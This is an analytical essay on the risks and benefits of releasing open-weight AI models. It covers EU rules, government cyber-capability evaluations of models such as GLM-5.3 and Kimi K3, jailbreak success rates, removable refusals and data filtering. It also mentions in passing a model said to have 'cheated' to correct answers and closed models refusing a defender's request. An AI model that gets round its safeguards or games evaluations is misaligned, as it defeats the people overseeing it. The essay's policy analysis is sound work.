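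The exemption can also reduce what regulators know about risk. An ordinary developer must document how it tested its model and what it found, and show this to regulators if they ask. An exempt developer must publicly describe the model's abilities and limitations, but it doesn't have to keep these records for regulators. Outsiders can download the weights and run their own tests, but only after release, and they may lack the money or expertise to look for the worst dangers.

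Qiu and colleagues leave safety risks out of their calculation and acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider them. The Act deals with the largest risks by denying the exemption to models with systemic risk, so DeepSeek or Nvidia cannot avoid testing a frontier model by choosing a permissive license. This testing requirement is the part of the rules most clearly related to safety, and it applies equally to closed models.

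The EU's rules leave two gaps. First, a specialized biology model may not count as general-purpose, because the European Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well. Nvidia's CodonFM could therefore fall outside the duties for general-purpose models, whatever its license. Second, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses a lot of computing compared with the original training. The Commission expects few changes to qualify, and removing safeguards takes very little computing.

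Some of the duties for systemic risk are also less useful once the weights are public. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to track serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. But a developer can track few incidents involving downloaded copies, and attackers don't need to steal weights that are publicly available.

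## How much risk released weights add

To judge how much danger a release adds, a regulator has to measure what the model can do and compare that with what people could already do. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan have published measurements of several open-weight models. Nearly all of these measurements concern hacking, partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

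### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes two kinds of test.

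In the first test, models attempted 70 short tasks, with five tries at each. The easiest tasks need a general technical background, and the hardest usually need ten or more years of experience in computer security. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model that was five months older.

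The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

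Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found that open models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, puts the gap in general abilities at four to eight months.

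The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and combined the results of many tests on one scale. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

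### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger open models followed within weeks. All three governments used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model must write a working attack, and it scores up to 16 points depending on how much control the attack gives. The table shows scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Tested by | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
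|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2026 | 21% | – | – | 38% |
| Britain and United States, July 2026 | 24% | 32% | – | – |
| Japan, October 2026 | 21% | – | 52% | 33% |

Kimi K3 was moderately more capable than GLM-5.2. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it did not achieve full control, which lets an attacker run any code, for any of the 41 flaws tested. The most capable closed models did so for 20 on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access.

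Zhipu's GLM-5.3, announced on August 14, was a much larger step. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it achieved full control for seven flaws, compared with none for GLM-5.2. Attempting all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 only, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 61%, counting the best of three attempts at each task. In July it had measured 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April that Anthropic offered only to selected defenders. The results suggest that an open model came close to Mythos Preview on this test within four to five months. They do not show that GLM-5.3 was better, because the scoring may have differed. AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump.

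The gap seems to be longer for complete attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). But Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3.

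### What the tests can miss

These tests can overstate the danger. A real browser has further protections around V8, so an attacker who controls V8 does not yet control the computer. The flaws in ExploitBench are also public, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. In separate tests of whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, Irregular concluded that memorized code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined.

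Tests can also badly understate the risk. Japan's institute at first gave GLM-5.3 a score of 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. When staff read the logs, they found that the model had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, including one that controlled whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. A less careful tester might have declared the model harmless. Attackers can also try many settings, and they have much more time to do so than a government institute preparing a report.

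Further training can also make a model more capable after its release. Zhipu did not train a new base model for GLM-5.3 but started from the one behind GLM-5.2, so all the gains came from later training, according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Zhipu wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from June, so a capable group could in principle have trained it further in the same direction. The group would have needed much of Zhipu's data, skill and computing power, but tests of GLM-5.2 as released could not have shown how much more capable it could become.

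Government testing has large gaps. In early December 2026, NIST, the agency that contains CAISI, listed assessments of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but none of Muse Spark Open, so the main public evidence about the strongest American open-weight model still comes from Meta. The British, American and Japanese tests had no human participants, so they don't measure uplift. NIST is accepting comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

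For biology, CAISI tested only how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking results, so the estimate of four to seven months does not show how far open models trail closed ones in helping someone make a weapon.

### How well safeguards last

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks without stating a harmful purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, and GLM-5.3 attempted all 13 of Irregular's attacks.

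Anthropic staff tried simple ways of getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards without changing the model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, and never worked on Claude models with their usual protections. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in this result, but Irregular's experience is consistent with it.

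All these figures are for unmodified models. CAISI treats its own results as a minimum because people who run a model themselves can remove its refusals. AISI agrees that someone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Zhipu told the reporters Baptista and Chen that it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training necessarily comes with a downloaded copy. The company also held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Chinese developers often wait at least that long for commercial reasons, so the delay alone is weak evidence that the tests could have stopped the release.

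Safeguards on an open-weight model still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, and many companies that host models will leave them in place. The safeguards offer much less protection against the determined attackers who could do the most damage.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats and training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered ones on tests of the subject, but just as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to train the missing material into them. The filtered models withstood far more of this training than models that had learned the material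 and received safety training afterward.

This is the most promising result so far for open weights, because the protection is in the weights and is hard to undo. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may be able to work out the information its developer removed.

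OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba have all filtered some dangerous material out of their training data. The results from Meta and Moonshot are less encouraging than those of the small experiment. Meta's first Muse Spark still received a high biological risk rating before other safeguards, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement at hacking.

Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen needs particular facts, many of which ordinary users never need. Hacking depends more on skill at reading code and solving long problems, which developers want their models to have. For example, GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew as Zhipu trained it to be a better programmer.

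### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open release often reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, not by the model's abilities alone. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument systematically in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to compare open models with closed models and existing tools such as web search, and to account for defenses already in place. They found that most earlier studies had not done enough to establish how much risk open models added.

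The US government's 2024 review of open weights relied on the same idea. Developers have also used it, but with different baselines. Meta compared Llama 3.1 with the internet and with a closed model. OpenAI deliberately made a version of gpt-oss more dangerous, then compared it mainly with rival open models and its own o3. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek's latest open model.

The argument is sound for a single decision, because a release cannot cause harm that would have happened anyway. It is weaker when applied to a series of decisions. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts think serious danger begins at 60. Six firms then release models in turn, and a reviewer approves any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best one already available.

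| Release | Score | Added to the best open model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| Fifth | 65 | 5 | 25 |
| Sixth | 70 | 5 | 30 |

The reviewer approves all six releases, which together add 30 points. The fourth takes open models into the dangerous range, but the reviewer sees the same small increase each time. Each approval also makes the next one easier, because the new model then counts as already available.

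The last few points on a benchmark may matter much more than the first few. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 but still never gained full control. GLM-5.3 did gain full control, which could make a large practical difference to an attacker.

How much risk a release appears to add depends on which model it is compared with. In Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's model, so its release did not raise the best open score on that test. But it scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier.

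A reviewer could avoid the problem by measuring every model against a fixed date or by setting an absolute limit. In the example, a limit of 59 would stop the fourth release. But a fixed limit works well only if the first developer to reach it complies. Once a model that scores 70 is freely available, forbidding one that scores 65 denies people its benefits and hardly hinders attackers.

### When one firm's restraint matters

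Firms use the same reasoning to argue that if they hold back a model, someone else will release a similar one. Hedlin makes this argument about countries in his case for American open models.

The argument that a release adds little risk is strongest when many others could soon release an equally dangerous model. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 50% chance of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, so a firm that holds back will probably prevent little in the long run. If there is only one such rival, holding back has a 50% chance of keeping such a model out of public hands for the whole year.

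But rivals do not act independently. Alibaba released the weights of a top-class model for the first time a few weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Meta promised to release Muse Spark 1.2 soon after. A release can reduce what other firms earn by staying closed, lower the standard they have to meet, and give them a model to learn from. If every firm justifies its own release by the others' likely releases, the argument may be true for each of them and still lead to an outcome that none would have chosen. Firms have little incentive to question the argument, since most of the harm falls on other people.

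Withholding weights can also give defenders time to prepare when release is inevitable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar abilities became widely available. A four-month delay is useful if defenders can repair the flaws in that time. It is less useful if they don't get early access to the model or are slow to install the repairs.

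The reply fails most clearly when a firm is well ahead of every open model. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview, attackers could have had such abilities without safeguards several months before GLM-5.3. By contrast, keeping GLM-5.2 closed would have delayed attackers' access to a model that capable by about a month, because Kimi K3, which was better at hacking, came out in July.

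### Evidence that open weights help defenders

The best-documented case is Hugging Face's defense against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, when it used GLM after closed models refused to help. Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It is unusually good at running open models, and a typical hospital or town council could not have done the same at short notice.

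Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 largely as a tool for defense. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company said it had used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. These are the company's own figures, and finding a vulnerability protects users only once someone fixes it. Still, so many findings suggest that open models can be very useful for this work.

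Anthropic published no weights, yet its approach led to more known discoveries of vulnerabilities. The counts are not comparable, since the teams searched different software with different resources, but they show that defenders can benefit from a closed model. Open weights add access for people whom a closed developer would not select. Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have such tools too.

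Price also matters. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that tasks both models always solved cost an average of $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. In another comparison, the averages were $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. A small security team can therefore check far more code for the same money. Criminals benefit from the same lower prices, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were worried about this.

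Open weights also help safety researchers. AISI says that some of its work on understanding models requires access to the weights, and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Zhipu. But many studies would work just as well with a year-old model, and a developer could give trusted researchers private access to a newer one. Helping research is therefore a strong reason to release some capable models, but a weaker reason to release every new one immediately.

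### Known misuse and what nobody can see

Some misuse is well documented. People have used open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Japan's institute also mentions a reported case in which attackers took over a victim's cloud computers and ran an open-weight model on them, where no AI company could see the requests.

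In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects private models to help criminals at many stages of an attack. He describes small groups managing teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them. Anthropic has already documented similar work by criminals and spies who used Claude, which it could do because they sent their requests to its computers. If they had used a downloaded model, investigators would have needed to find it on a seized machine or work backward from traces in the victim's network.

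Counts of known cases are biased toward closed models because investigators are less likely to identify the model when it is open. Suppose, for illustration, that they identify it in half of the attacks that involve closed models but in only 5% of those that involve open ones. If they know of ten cases with closed models and two with open models, the true numbers would be about 20 and 40. Nobody knows the real percentages, so the example shows only that a short list of incidents cannot establish that open models are rarely misused.

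Even a long list of attacks involving open-weight models cannot establish that these models make attacks more common. A criminal who used an open model might have succeeded with a closed one or with no AI at all. To measure the added harm, researchers would have to know how many attacks there would have been without the release, which is hard to estimate because attackers were already increasing their use of all kinds of AI.

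Better records would help somewhat. Companies that host open models can watch for misuse on their own servers, and investigators could routinely report which model an attacker used when they can tell. Neither practice would reveal much about people who run a model at home. It is also too early to expect much evidence about the newest models. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for little more than three months, and victims may take longer than that to discover a break-in.
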